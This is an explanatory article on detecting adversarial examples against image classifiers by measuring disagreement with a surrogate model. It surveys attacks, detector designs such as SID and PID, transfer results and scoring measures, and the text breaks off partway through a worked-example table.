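# Detecting adversarial examples with a surrogate model, and the cost in false positives

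## Adversarial examples and the idea of asking a second model

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly to make a machine-learning model get it wrong. The input is usually an image that looks like the original to a person, but that the model puts in a different class. Some defences try to make the model harder to fool, while detectors leave the model unchanged and try to identify altered inputs. One family of detectors runs a second model, the surrogate, on the same input and flags the input when the two models' outputs differ too much.

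### Classifiers, attacks and the size of a change

The protected model, f, is a classifier. It takes an input x, and its final step, the softmax, produces a number between 0 and 1 for each class. The numbers add up to 1, so people usually read them as probabilities. The class with the largest number is the predicted label, and that number is the model's confidence. A classifier with ten classes might return 0.93 for "airplane" and spread the other 0.07 over the remaining nine.

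*Feature Squeezing* (Xu, Evans and Qi, 2017) gives the usual formal definition of an adversarial example. The attacker starts from an input x that a classifier f labels correctly and looks for an x′ such that f(x′) ≠ f(x) and Δ(x, x′) ≤ ε, where Δ measures the distance between the two inputs and ε is the largest distance allowed. In a targeted attack, the attacker also chooses which wrong class f should output. The limit ε is a substitute for the condition that a person would not notice the change, which is hard to model directly.

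Most results use one of two distances. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single value in the image. The L2 norm is ordinary Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Digital images store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and a common L∞ limit is 8/255, which lets every value change by up to eight steps. Two alterations can have almost the same L2 distance but very different L∞ distances. For example, images in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, have 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 values in total. If every value shifts by 8/255 (on a scale from 0 to 1), the L2 distance is about 1.74. If only one pixel changes, from black to white, the L2 distance is 1.73, but the L∞ distance is 1, the maximum, instead of 8/255.

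The limits on perturbation size also vary a good deal between papers. *Prediction Inconsistency Helps Achieve Generalizable Detection of Adversarial Examples* (Han, Lin and colleagues, 2025) mostly uses L∞ limits of 1/255 and 8/255. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Using Surrogate Models* (Feldsar, Mayer and Rauber, 2023) uses 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, or roughly 26/255 to 77/255. The two studies' detection figures are therefore for rather different attacks, even where the attacks have the same name.

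Nine attacks recur in the results. Most of them follow the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the input raises f's loss fastest. (The loss is the measure of error that training tries to make small.)

| Attack | What it optimises |
|---|---|
| FGSM (fast gradient sign method) | f's loss, in a single step that moves every value by the same amount |
| BIM (basic iterative method) | The same loss, over many small steps within the limit |
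| PGD (projected gradient descent) | The same loss, from a random starting point within the limit |
| Carlini–Wagner | The size of the change, together with a term that puts a wrong class ahead |
| DeepFool | The L2 distance to the nearest class boundary |
| JSMA (Jacobian-based saliency map attack) | The score of a chosen wrong class, through changes to only a few pixels |
| Universal perturbation | One change that makes f err on most inputs |
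| Square | The true class's lead over its closest rival, by random search on f's scores, without gradients |
| AutoAttack | Several goals in turn: it combines two refined versions of PGD, a minimum-distance attack and Square |

### What the attacker knows, and two meanings of "surrogate"

The US standards institute, NIST (2025), classifies attacks by the attacker's knowledge. A white-box attacker knows everything about the system, including the training data and the model's architecture. A black-box attacker can send inputs and read the outputs, but knows little or nothing else. A grey-box attacker is somewhere in between, and definitions vary. In *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models*, by Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and colleagues (2021), the grey-box attacker has the training data but not the architecture. Feldsar and colleagues give the example of an attacker who has the architecture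 but not the weights.

An attacker can have white-box access to f without knowing that a detector exists. The headline figures for surrogate detectors mostly measure performance against this kind of attacker. An adaptive attacker knows the detector exists and tries to fool f without triggering the detector.

Black-box attackers often rely on transfer, where an adversarial example made against one model also fools another. The attacker trains a stand-in for f, attacks the stand-in with full knowledge of it, and sends the resulting examples to f. Much of the literature also calls this stand-in a "surrogate". In one article, Feldsar and colleagues use the word for both the defender's extra models and the classifier on which a grey-box attacker prepares attacks.

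The defender's surrogate, written g, runs alongside f and receives every input that f receives. The attacker's stand-in, also called a surrogate, is used only to prepare attacks, and the defender never sees it. The stand-in is useful when adversarial examples transfer between models, while g is useful when they don't.

### Measuring a detector

A surrogate detector gives each input a disagreement score and flags the input if the score exceeds a threshold. Aldahdooh and colleagues define the two basic measures. The detection rate is the share of successful adversarial examples (altered inputs that fooled f) that the detector flags. The false-positive rate is the share of clean inputs that it flags.

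The detection rate counts only successful attacks, which can be a small share of the images the attacker altered. Feldsar and colleagues found that FGSM at its weakest setting fooled their model for MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, only about 8% of the time. They count alarms on failed attacks separately, because a failed attack may be the early stage of a better one.

Suppose an attacker alters 1,000 images and 900 of them fool f, and that the detector also sees 1,000 clean images. With invented counts, three thresholds might give this:

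| Threshold | Successful adversarial examples flagged (of 900) | Clean inputs flagged (of 1,000) | Detection rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 720 | 10 | 80% | 1% |
| Medium | 810 | 50 | 90% | 5% |
| Low | 864 | 200 | 96% | 20% |

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the detection rate against the false-positive rate for every possible threshold. The area under it, the AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen adversarial example scores higher than a randomly chosen clean input. Random scoring gives an AUC of 50%, and perfect separation gives 100%. The AUC is convenient for comparing detectors because it doesn't require choosing a threshold. But the number of alarms depends on the threshold, so an operator can't predict it from the AUC alone.

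The harm a false positive does depends on how the system handles a flagged input. The system can refuse to classify the input, as Han and colleagues intend. Xu and colleagues mention a drone that flies back to its base, and an online service whose operator uses a log of alarms to find and exclude malicious clients. A system can also pass the input to a person. NIST describes a commercial detector of phishing pages that combines several models and sends uncertain cases to security analysts. Among 4,600 such cases, researchers identified 100 adversarial examples, about one in 46. The attackers had made them by cropping, masking or blurring, not with any of the optimisation methods in the table of attacks.

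### Why a second model might help

Low confidence from f is a poor sign of a PGD attack, so a defender cannot replace g by simply distrusting inputs on which f is unsure. PGD keeps raising the loss after f has already gone wrong, and f ends up very sure of the wrong class. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) reports a test of this rule on 14 models under PGD. Using low confidence as the alarm gave an AUC of 37.0% at a limit of 2/255, 10.5% at 4/255 and 2.3% at 8/255, all far below the 50% expected by chance. At 8/255, f was less confident about the adversarial example than about the clean image in only about 2% of random pairs.

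Flagging high confidence instead of low confidence doesn't work either, because other attacks stop near the class boundary, where f's confidence is low. An attacker can therefore produce examples with confidence above or below the average for clean images. On CIFAR-10, Xu and colleagues measured f's average confidence at 92% on clean images, 95% on adversarial examples from BIM and 73% on those from DeepFool.

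Surrogate detectors assume that an alteration an attacker has fitted to f will often fail on a model that learned differently, and that f and this other model will still agree on most clean inputs. Feldsar and colleagues connect the first assumption to an argument about the cause of adversarial examples. If these exploit the fine detail to which a deep network has overfitted, then a much simpler model, which fits its data in another way, should react differently to the same alteration. That explanation is contested, but the first assumption requires only that the two models react differently, whatever the reason.

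Han and colleagues show that difference in a small experiment on CIFAR-10. They used VGG19, a convolutional network (the standard older design for images), as f and collected images that it labelled "airplane". Some were clean images of aeroplanes, and the others were pictures of something else that PGD had altered, within 8/255, until f called them aeroplanes. They then measured how much confidence four other models gave to "airplane". On the clean images all four gave high confidence, though the confidence of CLIP, a model trained on pairs of images and captions, was slightly lower. On the adversarial examples three gave low confidence. These were CLIP, a vision transformer (a newer design with a different internal structure) and a convolutional network that had undergone adversarial training, which means training on adversarial examples to resist them. The fourth, an ordinary convolutional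 network called ResNet34, was fooled along with f even though its architecture differs from VGG19's.

A g similar to f may detect attacks better than a dissimilar one, at least when the models locate objects in a scene. In *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026), the best pairs had similar architectures, and pairs with different architectures gave a lower AUC. Attacks transferred easily between the similar models, but the two models then got the number, labels and sizes of objects wrong in different ways, and the detector picked up the mismatch. This result probably does not carry over to plain classification, where two fooled models each output a single label and have far fewer ways to differ. It does show that an attack can fool both models and still make them disagree.

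### How the idea developed

In 2017, Xu and colleagues sorted existing detectors into three groups. Some compared an input with the statistics of clean data, and some trained a classifier on adversarial examples. The third group, which they call prediction inconsistency, measured how much several models disagreed on an input, since "one adversarial example may not fool every DNN model" (a DNN is a deep neural network). Their example is a method by Feinman and colleagues that used dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network, to get many slightly different versions of f at test time. These versions often disagreed on adversarial inputs but rarely on clean ones. Feature squeezing belongs to the same group, but it uses only f and compares its predictions on the original input and a simplified copy.

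Monteiro, Albuquerque and colleagues (2018), in *Generalizable Adversarial Examples Detection Based on Bi-model Decision Mismatch*, objected that both methods query the same network twice. Versions of f that differ only by dropout share most of their structure, so an attack that follows the gradient of one tends to work on the rest. They proposed using two independently trained networks with clearly different structures and similar accuracy. For CIFAR-10 they chose VGG16 and ResNet50, which classified 92.5% and 92.0% of the test images correctly. The detector joins the two sets of class probabilities into one list of 20 numbers and passes it to a support vector machine, a standard two-way classifier, which labels the input "clean" or "attack".

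They trained this last classifier on 10,000 images, about half of which an attacker had altered. Each attack targeted one of the two networks, chosen at random, and increased the distortion only until that network made an error, so the altered images stayed close to the originals. Detection rates were between 91% and 97% for FGSM, BIM, JSMA and DeepFool on both CIFAR-10 and MNIST. The detector also worked on attacks that were not in its training data. After training on DeepFool alone, it judged 91 to 92% of CIFAR-10 images correctly under each of six other kinds of alteration. Training on crude alterations worked less well. A detector trained only on blurred images judged 67% of images correctly against DeepFool, where guessing gives about 50%.

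These figures are good for such a simple design, but they call for caution. Monteiro and colleagues don't report a false-positive rate. For FGSM, accuracy and detection rate were both 93% on an equal mix of clean and adversarial images, which implies that the detector flagged about 7% of clean images. Their AUC also equals their accuracy to two decimals for every attack on both datasets. This happens when AUC is computed from yes-or-no answers instead of graded scores, so the AUC probably doesn't show how the detector would perform at stricter thresholds. They write that the method needs no prior knowledge of how attackers make adversarial examples, but its support vector machine learns from such examples. Aldahdooh and colleagues therefore classify it as supervised detection. The study also didn't test attacks designed to fool both networks at once.

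Later work kept the comparison but relied less on training against known attacks. Feldsar and colleagues compare f with shallow models that imitate it and set the alarm thresholds on clean data, although they still use some adversarial examples to choose which surrogates to combine. *Detecting Adversarial Examples via Classification Difference of a Robust Surrogate Model* (Peng, Deng and colleagues, 2023) uses a convolutional network that resists adversarial examples as the surrogate. Han and colleagues run a vision transformer alongside f, with no trained detector, and flag the input when the transformer gives too little probability to f's label.

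## Choosing and training the surrogate

The surrogate g has to agree with f on clean inputs and disagree with it on adversarial examples, and these requirements conflict. A perfect copy of f never raises a false alarm, but any input that fools f also fools the copy. A model that picks one of ten classes at random disagrees with f on about 90% of inputs, whether they are adversarial or clean.

*Reducing Adversarial Example Transferability Using Gradient Regularization* (2019) proposes replacing a model M with two models, M₁ and M₂, whose outputs stay close to M's on the training data but which are trained to resist different sets of adversarial examples. An input counts as adversarial when |M₁(x) − M₂(x)| exceeds a threshold. Most designs instead keep the original model f unchanged and adjust only the surrogate g. *Less is More* (2018) did this by training g on a culled version of f's training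 set, with no change to the structure of f. It compared the two outputs using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one set of probabilities differs from another. The comparison had difficulty with very small distortions, so it became one part of a larger detection system.

The accuracy of the two models limits how often they can disagree on clean inputs. Monteiro and colleagues' two networks have accuracies of 92.5% and 92.0%, so their labels must differ on at least 0.5% of clean images, the gap between the two accuracies. They can differ on at most 15.5%, the sum of the two error rates, because at least one model is wrong wherever the labels differ. The more mistakes the models share, the closer the disagreement rate is to the minimum. A defender can therefore reduce false alarms by training g to repeat f's mistakes, or by finding a g that makes few mistakes of its own.

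### Shallow models that imitate f

Feldsar and colleagues run f on its training images, record its predictions, and train five shallow models to reproduce those predictions instead of the true labels. The models learn in very different ways, which lowers the risk that a single attack affects them all.

| Shallow model | How it chooses a class |
|---|---|
| k-nearest neighbours | Takes the most common class among the most similar training inputs |
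| Decision tree | Applies a sequence of rules, each on one feature |
| Naive Bayes | Combines the evidence from each feature as if the features were independent |
| Logistic regression | Computes a weighted sum of the features for each class, then applies a softmax |
| Support vector machine | Uses the boundary that leaves the widest margin between classes |

They also tried three kinds of input. The simplest is the raw image, with its rows of pixels joined into one list. This matches what f receives but loses the spatial arrangement of the pixels. The second, the histogram of oriented gradients, records which way the edges run in each small part of the image. An MNIST digit of 28 by 28 pixels splits into 49 cells of 4 by 4, and eight edge directions per cell give 392 numbers.

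For the third kind, the surrogate reads the activations that f's last layer receives, which come after all the convolutional layers. Feldsar and colleagues rescale these activations and apply principal component analysis, which finds the combinations of features along which the data vary most. They keep the first 16, 32 or 64 combinations, hoping to discard those that mostly carry the attacker's alteration. They recommend 16 for SimpleNet, their smaller network for MNIST, and 64 for the two larger networks.

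On CIFAR-10 only the activations were usable, because surrogates trained on raw pixels or edge histograms reproduced f's predictions too poorly. A g that often misses f's label on clean images fails the first demand. The contrast with MNIST is not surprising. MNIST digits are centred and scaled to a standard size, so a given pixel means roughly the same thing in every image, whereas a dog in a photograph can be anywhere in the frame and in any pose. The layers of f handle most of that variation before they produce the activations, so the shallow model only has to redo the last step.

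The drawback is that g no longer classifies the image independently of f, because an attack on f has already altered the activations that g takes as input. The last layer of f also has the form of a logistic regression on those activations, so a logistic regression surrogate is nearly a copy of it, apart from the reduction to 64 components. Feldsar and colleagues rely on the argument that an attack is meant only to change the final classification, so the activations may still hold useful evidence of the true class. This seems more plausible for an attack that stops just across the class boundary than for PGD.

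Their results give some support to this worry. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, they compared the three kinds of input using a score that combines the detection rate with the false-positive rate. When the detector checked only whether the two labels matched, raw pixels did best and edge histograms came next. Activations did notably worse for three of the five models, all except naive Bayes and the support vector machine. On CIFAR-10, the same label check with activation-based surrogates caught only 20% of successful PGD examples at a limit of 0.2, so the surrogates usually gave the same wrong label as f. Comparing the full probabilities caught all of them, which shows that the attack still left a trace in the activations, but detection then depends on how confident g is in each class rather than on which class it chooses.

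The surrogate that copied f most accurately was not always the best detector. Activation-based surrogates copied f best overall. Among them, the support vector machine was not the most accurate, but it usually detected attacks better than the others in Feldsar and colleagues' tests. This is because accuracy in copying f measures only the first of the two demands on a surrogate. Feldsar and colleagues set each surrogate's training options by picking the most accurate version, which is a weakness because a slightly less accurate version might have detected more attacks.

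Feldsar and colleagues combine surrogates to make up for some of the weaknesses of individual ones. Five models give 31 possible combinations, and they choose the one that scores best on a small set of adversarial examples. The detector flags an input if enough surrogates in that combination vote to flag it. Compared with the best single surrogate, this raised the combined score by at most 0.11 points on MNIST and 2.08 on Fashion-MNIST, but by up to 10.50 on CIFAR-10, where the individual surrogates were weakest.

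The structure of f also matters. On MNIST, the shallow surrogates worked better when f was a much deeper network than when it was SimpleNet. Feldsar and colleagues suggest that SimpleNet may not differ enough from the shallow models, and that the method may suit deeper networks in general. They leave testing this to later work, and results from two networks on one easy dataset are weak evidence for it.

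### A distilled network with extra robustness

In *Detecting Adversarial Examples via Classification Difference of a Robust Surrogate Model*, g also imitates f, but g is a convolutional network that reads the image itself. The detector flags the image if the two networks label it differently. The design starts from the observation that convolutional networks are modestly robust to adversarial examples made on other convolutional networks. But the ordinary ResNet34 in the experiment by Han and colleagues went wrong along with VGG19, so the design needs training that makes g harder to fool than an ordinary second network.

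The surrogate g is trained by distillation, in which one network (the student) learns from the output of another (the teacher, here f). In the usual form, the student learns to match all of the teacher's class probabilities, whereas ordinary training would give it only the correct label. Suppose f is given an unclear photograph of a cat and assigns 0.6 to "dog" and 0.4 to "cat". A surrogate trained only on true labels might well answer "cat", and the detector would flag a clean image. One trained to match f's probabilities is more likely to answer "dog" too, which is wrong but raises no alarm because the two models agree. Distillation is meant to reduce false positives in this way, by moving the models' rate of disagreement on clean images towards the lower end of the range that their accuracies allow.

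A black-box attacker also trains a model to imitate f, and attacks prepared on that model tend to transfer to f. Distillation on its own could therefore make g more vulnerable to the attacks it is supposed to expose. The 2023 design tries to avoid this by distilling g both to match f on clean images and to suppress the transfer of adversarial examples. It also adds a form of adversarial training against attacks on both networks at once.

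Robustness of this kind usually lowers accuracy on clean images. The VGG19 networks that Han and colleagues trained for CIFAR-10 were 92.2% accurate on clean images after ordinary training and 74.2% after adversarial training. If the first of these were f and the second were g, their labels would differ on at least 18% of clean images, far too many for a detector that flags every difference. A distilled g has to become robust with a much smaller loss of accuracy. On CIFAR-10 and a 20-class selection from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, *Detecting Adversarial Examples via Classification Difference of a Robust Surrogate Model* reports effective detection of unfamiliar adversarial examples and much better performance than earlier detectors.

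### The same network on a transformed image

*Detecting Adversarial Examples from Sensitivity Inconsistency of Spatial-Transform Domain* (Tian, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) starts from the shape of the decision boundary, the surface that separates one class from another in the space of possible images. Earlier work had found that the boundary near a typical image is flat in most directions and sharply curved in a few. An attacker looking for the shortest way across tends to cross at a curved part, where the boundary bulges towards the image. If g's boundary differed from f's only at those bulges, g would agree with f on clean images but disagree on many adversarial examples.

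They write this as an optimisation problem. The defender chooses the surrogate g to minimise the largest value of ‖f(x) − g(x)‖² over all clean inputs x, subject to the condition that ‖f(x′) − g(x′)‖² ≥ ξ for every adversarial example x′. The objective therefore depends on how closely f and g agree on the worst clean input, not the average one. The condition keeps their outputs apart on adversarial examples, and ξ sets the minimum squared difference.

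The direct way to solve the problem would be to add the condition to g's training loss, but Tian and colleagues argue that this easily leads to overfitting. They change what g sees instead. A wavelet transform splits the image into four smaller images (sub-bands), one holding the coarse content and three holding fine detail. The first step of g is a weighted sum of the four:

x̃ = w₁x_LL + w₂x_LH + w₃x_HL + w₄x_HH

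Here x_LL is the coarse image, the other three are the detail images, and g learns the four weights during training. The result goes into a network with the same architecture as f, apart from the size of its input. Tian and colleagues keep the architecture so that g classifies clean images about as well as f does. They change the input because they think networks trained on the same kind of input tend to learn similar boundaries, including the curved parts, even when their architectures differ.

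The transform has to lose some information for this to work. Tian and colleagues prove a theorem for linear classifiers, assuming that the images in each class follow a Gaussian distribution. If f and g never differ by more than δ on clean inputs, the theorem gives a minimum probability that they differ by more than δ + t on an adversarial example. In a simulation with ten classes, that probability stayed above 95% even with t at 60% of δ. But the guarantee disappears if the transform is invertible, meaning that the original image can be recovered exactly. A linear classifier can undo an invertible linear transform, so g could end up equivalent to f.

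A second theorem covers quadratic classifiers, but neither theorem covers deep networks. For deep networks, Tian and colleagues measured the two quantities directly, using a VGG network on CIFAR-10 and adversarial examples from DeepFool. The largest difference on clean images fell to 5.95 during training, and ξ was 7.11. The separation is in the right direction but much narrower than the theory gives for its simulated data.

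The finished system, the Sensitivity Inconsistency Detector (SID), subtracts g's output from f's for each class and passes the differences to a small neural network instead of applying a threshold. The network learns to distinguish three categories: adversarial examples, clean images on which f and g agree, and clean images on which they disagree. The clean training images include copies with random noise as strong as the attack's alteration. In use, the detector treats the two clean categories as one. The third category is a sensible way to handle the imperfect agreement between f and g, because it gives the detector a chance to learn what disagreement on clean images looks like. However, the defender has to supply adversarial examples for training, which the two imitation designs need less or not at all.

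Tian and colleagues trained and tested the detector on the same attack each time. Their AUC figures cover CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers:

| Protected model and data | DeepFool | FGSM | BIM | Carlini–Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet34, CIFAR-10 | 97.08% | 94.79% | 99.38% | 96.56% |
| VGG19, CIFAR-10 | 98.32% | 84.92% | 96.55% | 95.61% |
| ResNet34, SVHN | 98.15% | 93.64% | 98.78% | 97.04% |
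| VGG19, SVHN | 98.78% | 94.41% | 99.83% | 95.55% |

Of the four detectors Tian and colleagues compared, SID had the highest AUC for DeepFool, BIM and Carlini–Wagner in every row of their results table. The exception was FGSM. For VGG19 on CIFAR-10, a detector that measures how far f's internal features lie from those of clean data reached 99.76% on that attack, against SID's 84.92%. SID also worked fairly well on attacks it had not trained on. With ResNet34 on CIFAR-10, its AUC stayed between 90% and just over 99% when they trained it on one of the four attacks and tested it on another.

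Han and colleagues later got worse results with SID. They trained it for their own VGG19 on CIFAR-10, again using the same attack for training and testing, and got an AUC of 86.8% for DeepFool and 85.5% for the weaker of two Carlini–Wagner settings. The average over ten attack settings was 87.6%, which dropped to 82.1% when the training examples came from attacks on a VGG16 instead of on f itself. Against PGD, SID reached 99.4% at 8/255 but only 68.1% at 1/255, where feature squeezing reached 83.8%. The result at 1/255 counts against Tian and colleagues' claim that SID has an advantage specifically when the alteration is small. Han and colleagues were testing a competitor to their own method, and their attack settings differed from those of Tian and colleagues. But they report tuning every competitor for its best performance, and I would put more weight on their lower figures as a guide to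 what another defender would get.

### A model of another architecture or training

Han and colleagues propose the Prediction Inconsistency Detector (PID), which uses a surrogate g trained separately on the task instead of one trained to imitate f. The two models differ in architecture, training, or both. The disagreement score is higher when g assigns less probability to f's label.

Han and colleagues compared three sorts of surrogate. The vision transformer ViT-L/16 is a large model trained on ImageNet, which they trained further on CIFAR-10 for the tests on that dataset. The version of CLIP they used needed no further training for either dataset, since CLIP can classify an image by matching it to descriptions of the classes. The third sort was an adversarially trained convolutional network, ResNet34 for CIFAR-10 and the newer ConvNeXt-S for ImageNet. The protected model was VGG19 on CIFAR-10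 and ResNet50 on ImageNet, in each case once with normal training and once with adversarial training. The average AUC over ten attack settings was:

| Surrogate g | CIFAR-10, normal f | CIFAR-10, adversarially trained f | ImageNet, normal f | ImageNet, adversarially trained f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/16 | 99.29% | 99.30% | 98.31% | 96.81% |
| CLIP | 98.36% | 98.37% | 95.34% | 94.28% |
| Adversarially trained ResNet34 | 95.14% | 92.75% | – | – |
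| Adversarially trained ConvNeXt-S | – | – | 96.93% | 95.06% |

The vision transformer performed best throughout. CLIP beat the adversarially trained network on CIFAR-10 but lost to it on ImageNet. Han and colleagues think the likely reason is ConvNeXt-S's higher accuracy than CLIP on clean ImageNet images. Because it is more accurate, it gives more probability to f's correct labels, which lowers the disagreement scores of clean images.

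The CIFAR-10 accuracies fit this explanation. VGG19 classified 92.2% of the test images correctly, the adversarially trained ResNet34 83.4%, and the vision transformer 98.4%. Of the images that VGG19 got right, ResNet34 must therefore have misclassified at least 9.5%, and the transformer at most 1.8%. Each of those errors gives a clean image a high disagreement score. Accuracy is probably not the only cause, because the surrogates also differ in architecture, size and training data, and the comparison doesn't vary these one at a time.

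ResNet34 was weakest against the smallest alterations. With a normally trained f, its AUC against PGD was 96.6% at 8/255 but only 88.2% at 1/255. At 1/255, PGD fooled VGG19 on just 38% of images, presumably those already close to a class boundary. A less accurate g is likely to have low confidence on many of the same images, so it may give the wrong label a fair amount of probability even though the attack has hardly affected g. The vision transformer's AUC was still 99.8% at 1/255.

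Similar training can also make the models too alike. When Han and colleagues applied adversarial training to f as well, ResNet34's average fell from 95.14% to 92.75%, while the averages for the transformer and CLIP on CIFAR-10 barely changed. They attribute the drop to the two adversarially trained networks disagreeing less on adversarial examples.

If g is much more accurate than f, the defender could use g alone as the classifier. On CIFAR-10 the transformer is right about six percentage points more often than VGG19, and the defender has to run it on every input anyway. One reason to keep both models is that an attacker would attack g directly if it were used alone, whereas a detector forces the attacker to deal with both. Another is that an organisation may be unable to replace f, for example because f is part of a certified product. Neither reason applies everywhere, and a defender who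 can use g alone should at least compare that option with running the pair.

The gap in accuracy also produces alarms that Han and colleagues' figures probably leave out, because they select images that f classifies correctly. A system in use can't make that selection. VGG19 is 92.2% accurate and the transformer is 98.4% accurate, so their labels must differ on at least 6% of all clean test images, mostly because the transformer is right where VGG19 is wrong. These alarms count as false positives because nobody has attacked the images, though the operator might still want the warning.

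### Transfer between architectures

The case for using a transformer as g depends on how often adversarial examples made on a convolutional network also fool a transformer. Han and colleagues cite Mahmood and colleagues (2021), who found that such examples often fail to fool vision transformers, possibly because the architectures differ. Newer measurements are more mixed, partly because they cover different directions of transfer and different attacker goals.

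An attack gets past a surrogate detector that compares labels only if it makes both models give the same wrong answer. Tests of targeted transfer come closest to measuring this, because they count a success only when the second model outputs the attacker's target class. *Everywhere Attack* (2025) reports that an existing attack succeeded between 0.6% and 2.8% of the time on average against three transformer-based models, and that the new attack raised those figures to 1.0% and 7.7%. Two of the three models, including a standard vision transformer, were much harder to fool than the third. The target class in these tests was chosen at random, and hitting it is harder than getting two models to agree on any wrong class, so the rates probably understate the risk to a detector. They are still low enough to suggest that agreement on a wrong label is hard to get by transfer alone.

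Untargeted attacks transfer far more easily, and an attacker can prepare them on a transformer. *Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision Transformers via Forward Propagation Refinement* (2025) describes an attack made on ViT-B, a mid-sized vision transformer. Its examples fooled convolutional networks 83.8% of the time and other vision transformers 84.7% of the time. Two earlier attacks made on the same model fooled convolutional networks about 75% of the time. If f were a typical convolutional network and g a typical transformer, at least 68% of the new attack's examples would fool both, because the two rates add up to 168.5%. The two models would still assign different wrong labels to some of those examples, which a detector could notice. But a difference in architecture gives much less protection when the attacker doesn't craft the examples on f.

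PID's own results show a milder version of the same weakness. One of the ten attack settings used VNI-FGSM, an attack designed to transfer between models, which Han and colleagues prepared on a VGG13 and used against VGG19. On CIFAR-10, the transformer's AUC was lowest against this attack, at 97.0% with a normally trained f and 94.9% with an adversarially trained one. Preparing the attack on a vision transformer would be a harder test. On ImageNet with a normally trained f, the adversarially trained ConvNeXt-S did slightly better against VNI-FGSM than the transformer did (98.7% versus 98.1%), so adversarial training may help more than a new architecture against transfer attacks.

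Attacks can transfer even more often within one family of models. On medical images, *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) found that attacks made on one vision transformer fooled others 91.1% to 93.4% of the time, compared with 72% to 82.4% between convolutional networks. A vision transformer is therefore a doubtful surrogate when f is also a vision transformer. Han and colleagues tested only convolutional networks as f, so their ranking doesn't show which surrogate to use in that case. An adversarially trained convolutional network seems a better candidate, if it is accurate enough on clean images.

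## Measuring the disagreement

For each input, the detector has to reduce the outputs of f and g to either a yes-or-no answer or a number to compare with a threshold. The choice of measure can matter more than the choice of surrogate. In one experiment by Han and colleagues, with the same models and images, the average AUC ranged from 78% to 99% depending on how the detector compared the outputs.

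### Labels, distances and confidence

Feldsar and colleagues define three checks. The simplest, Prediction Deviation, flags an input if f and g give it different labels. It has no threshold to adjust, so its false-positive rate is fixed at the share of clean inputs on which f and g disagree. Because the check ignores both models' confidence, it misses an adversarial example that pushes g into the same wrong class as f, even if g scores that class only slightly above the next. It also flags clean inputs on which both models score the same two classes almost equally but rank them in opposite order.

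Distance Deviation compares the full lists of class probabilities by adding up the absolute differences, which gives the L1 distance:

d(x) = ‖f(x) − g(x)‖₁ = |f₁(x) − g₁(x)| + |f₂(x) − g₂(x)| + … + |f_k(x) − g_k(x)|

Here k is the number of classes. The distance d(x) is 0 if the two lists are identical and 2 if each model puts all its probability on a different class. Half the distance is the amount of probability that would have to move between classes to turn one list into the other. The detector flags the input when d(x) exceeds a threshold.

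This measure depends little on whether the labels match. With ten classes, f and g can assign the same label and still be almost 1.8 apart, if f gives that label a probability of nearly 1 and g spreads its probability nearly evenly. They can also assign different labels and be almost 0 apart, if the top two labels are nearly tied in both. In practice, the distances separated clean inputs from adversarial examples fairly well. For a support vector machine trained on f's activations, Feldsar and colleagues found that the distances peaked near 0 for clean inputs and near 2 for adversarial examples on all three of their datasets.

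Confidence Drop flags an input if g's largest probability is below a threshold. The reasoning is that an alteration fitted to f may leave g unsure, even when f is very confident. Because the method uses only g's output, it doesn't strictly measure disagreement. It misses an adversarial example when g confidently predicts the true class and f predicts a different one, which is the clearest evidence a surrogate can provide. It also flags clean inputs for which g's largest probability is low because they are hard to classify.

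The last problem probably explains why Confidence Drop depends so much on the surrogate's input. On Fashion-MNIST it worked well with surrogates that took f's activations as input. With raw pixels or edge histograms, the score that combines detection rate and false-positive rate stayed below 50 out of 100. A shallow model that works from raw pixels is likely to have low confidence on many clean images, so its confidence can't fall much further on adversarial ones.

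Distance Deviation and Confidence Drop both need class probabilities. Logistic regression and naive Bayes produce these directly, but some shallow models don't. For a decision tree, Feldsar and colleagues use the share of each class among the training examples in the leaf that the input reaches, and for k-nearest neighbours, the share of each class among the neighbours. For the support vector machine, they use a standard calibration method that compares the classes in pairs. They require at least ten neighbours or ten examples per leaf, matching the number of classes, to make the shares meaningful. The probabilities are still coarse, because with ten neighbours they can only change in steps of 0.1, so many inputs will have exactly the same score.

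### Scores built on f's label

Han and colleagues tried four scores for their detector, PID. In each, y is the label that f assigns to the input x, and g_y(x) is the probability that g assigns to that label.

| Score | What it needs from f | Possible values |
|---|---|---|
| 1 − g_y(x) | The label | 0 to 1 |
| f_y(x) − g_y(x) | The label and its probability | Just above −1, up to 1 |
| L1 distance over f's n most probable classes | Those n probabilities | 0 to 2 |
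| L1 distance over all classes | Every probability | 0 to 2 |

The L1 distance over all classes is the same as Distance Deviation. PID uses 1 − g_y(x), which is close to a graded version of Prediction Deviation. If the labels differ, g gives some other class at least as much probability as y, so g_y(x) is at most 0.5 and the score is at least 0.5. Any threshold below 0.5 therefore flags every input that Prediction Deviation flags. It also flags inputs for which g predicts the same label as f but gives it low probability. This lets PID catch some adversarial examples that fool both models, as long as they fool g less thoroughly than f. PID misses adversarial examples when g gives high probability to the same wrong class as f.

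The difference f_y(x) − g_y(x) equals (1 − g_y(x)) − (1 − f_y(x)), so it is PID's usual score minus f's uncertainty. Subtracting f's uncertainty helps on a difficult clean image, where both models are somewhat uncertain and the two terms partly cancel. It hurts when an attack leaves f with low confidence in the wrong label, because it then lowers the score of an adversarial image.

The distance over the top n classes compares f's and g's probabilities only for the n classes that f ranks highest. This leaves out the many small differences among classes to which f gives low probability. But after a strong attack, the true class may be one of those, and the distance then omits the class to which g probably gives the most probability.

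### A worked example

The table uses invented probabilities for three classes (cat, dog and horse, in that order), and every picture shows a cat. The first two rows are an ordinary clean image and an ordinary adversarial example, and the others are cases where the scores give conflicting results.

| Input | f | g | Labels differ? | L1 distance | 1 − g_y | f_y − g_y | g's top probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
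| Clean | (0.95, 0.03, 0.02) | (0.70, 0.20, 0.10) | No | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.70 |
| Adversarial | (0.05, 0.90, 0.05) | (0.60, 0.30, 0.10) | Yes | 1.20 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
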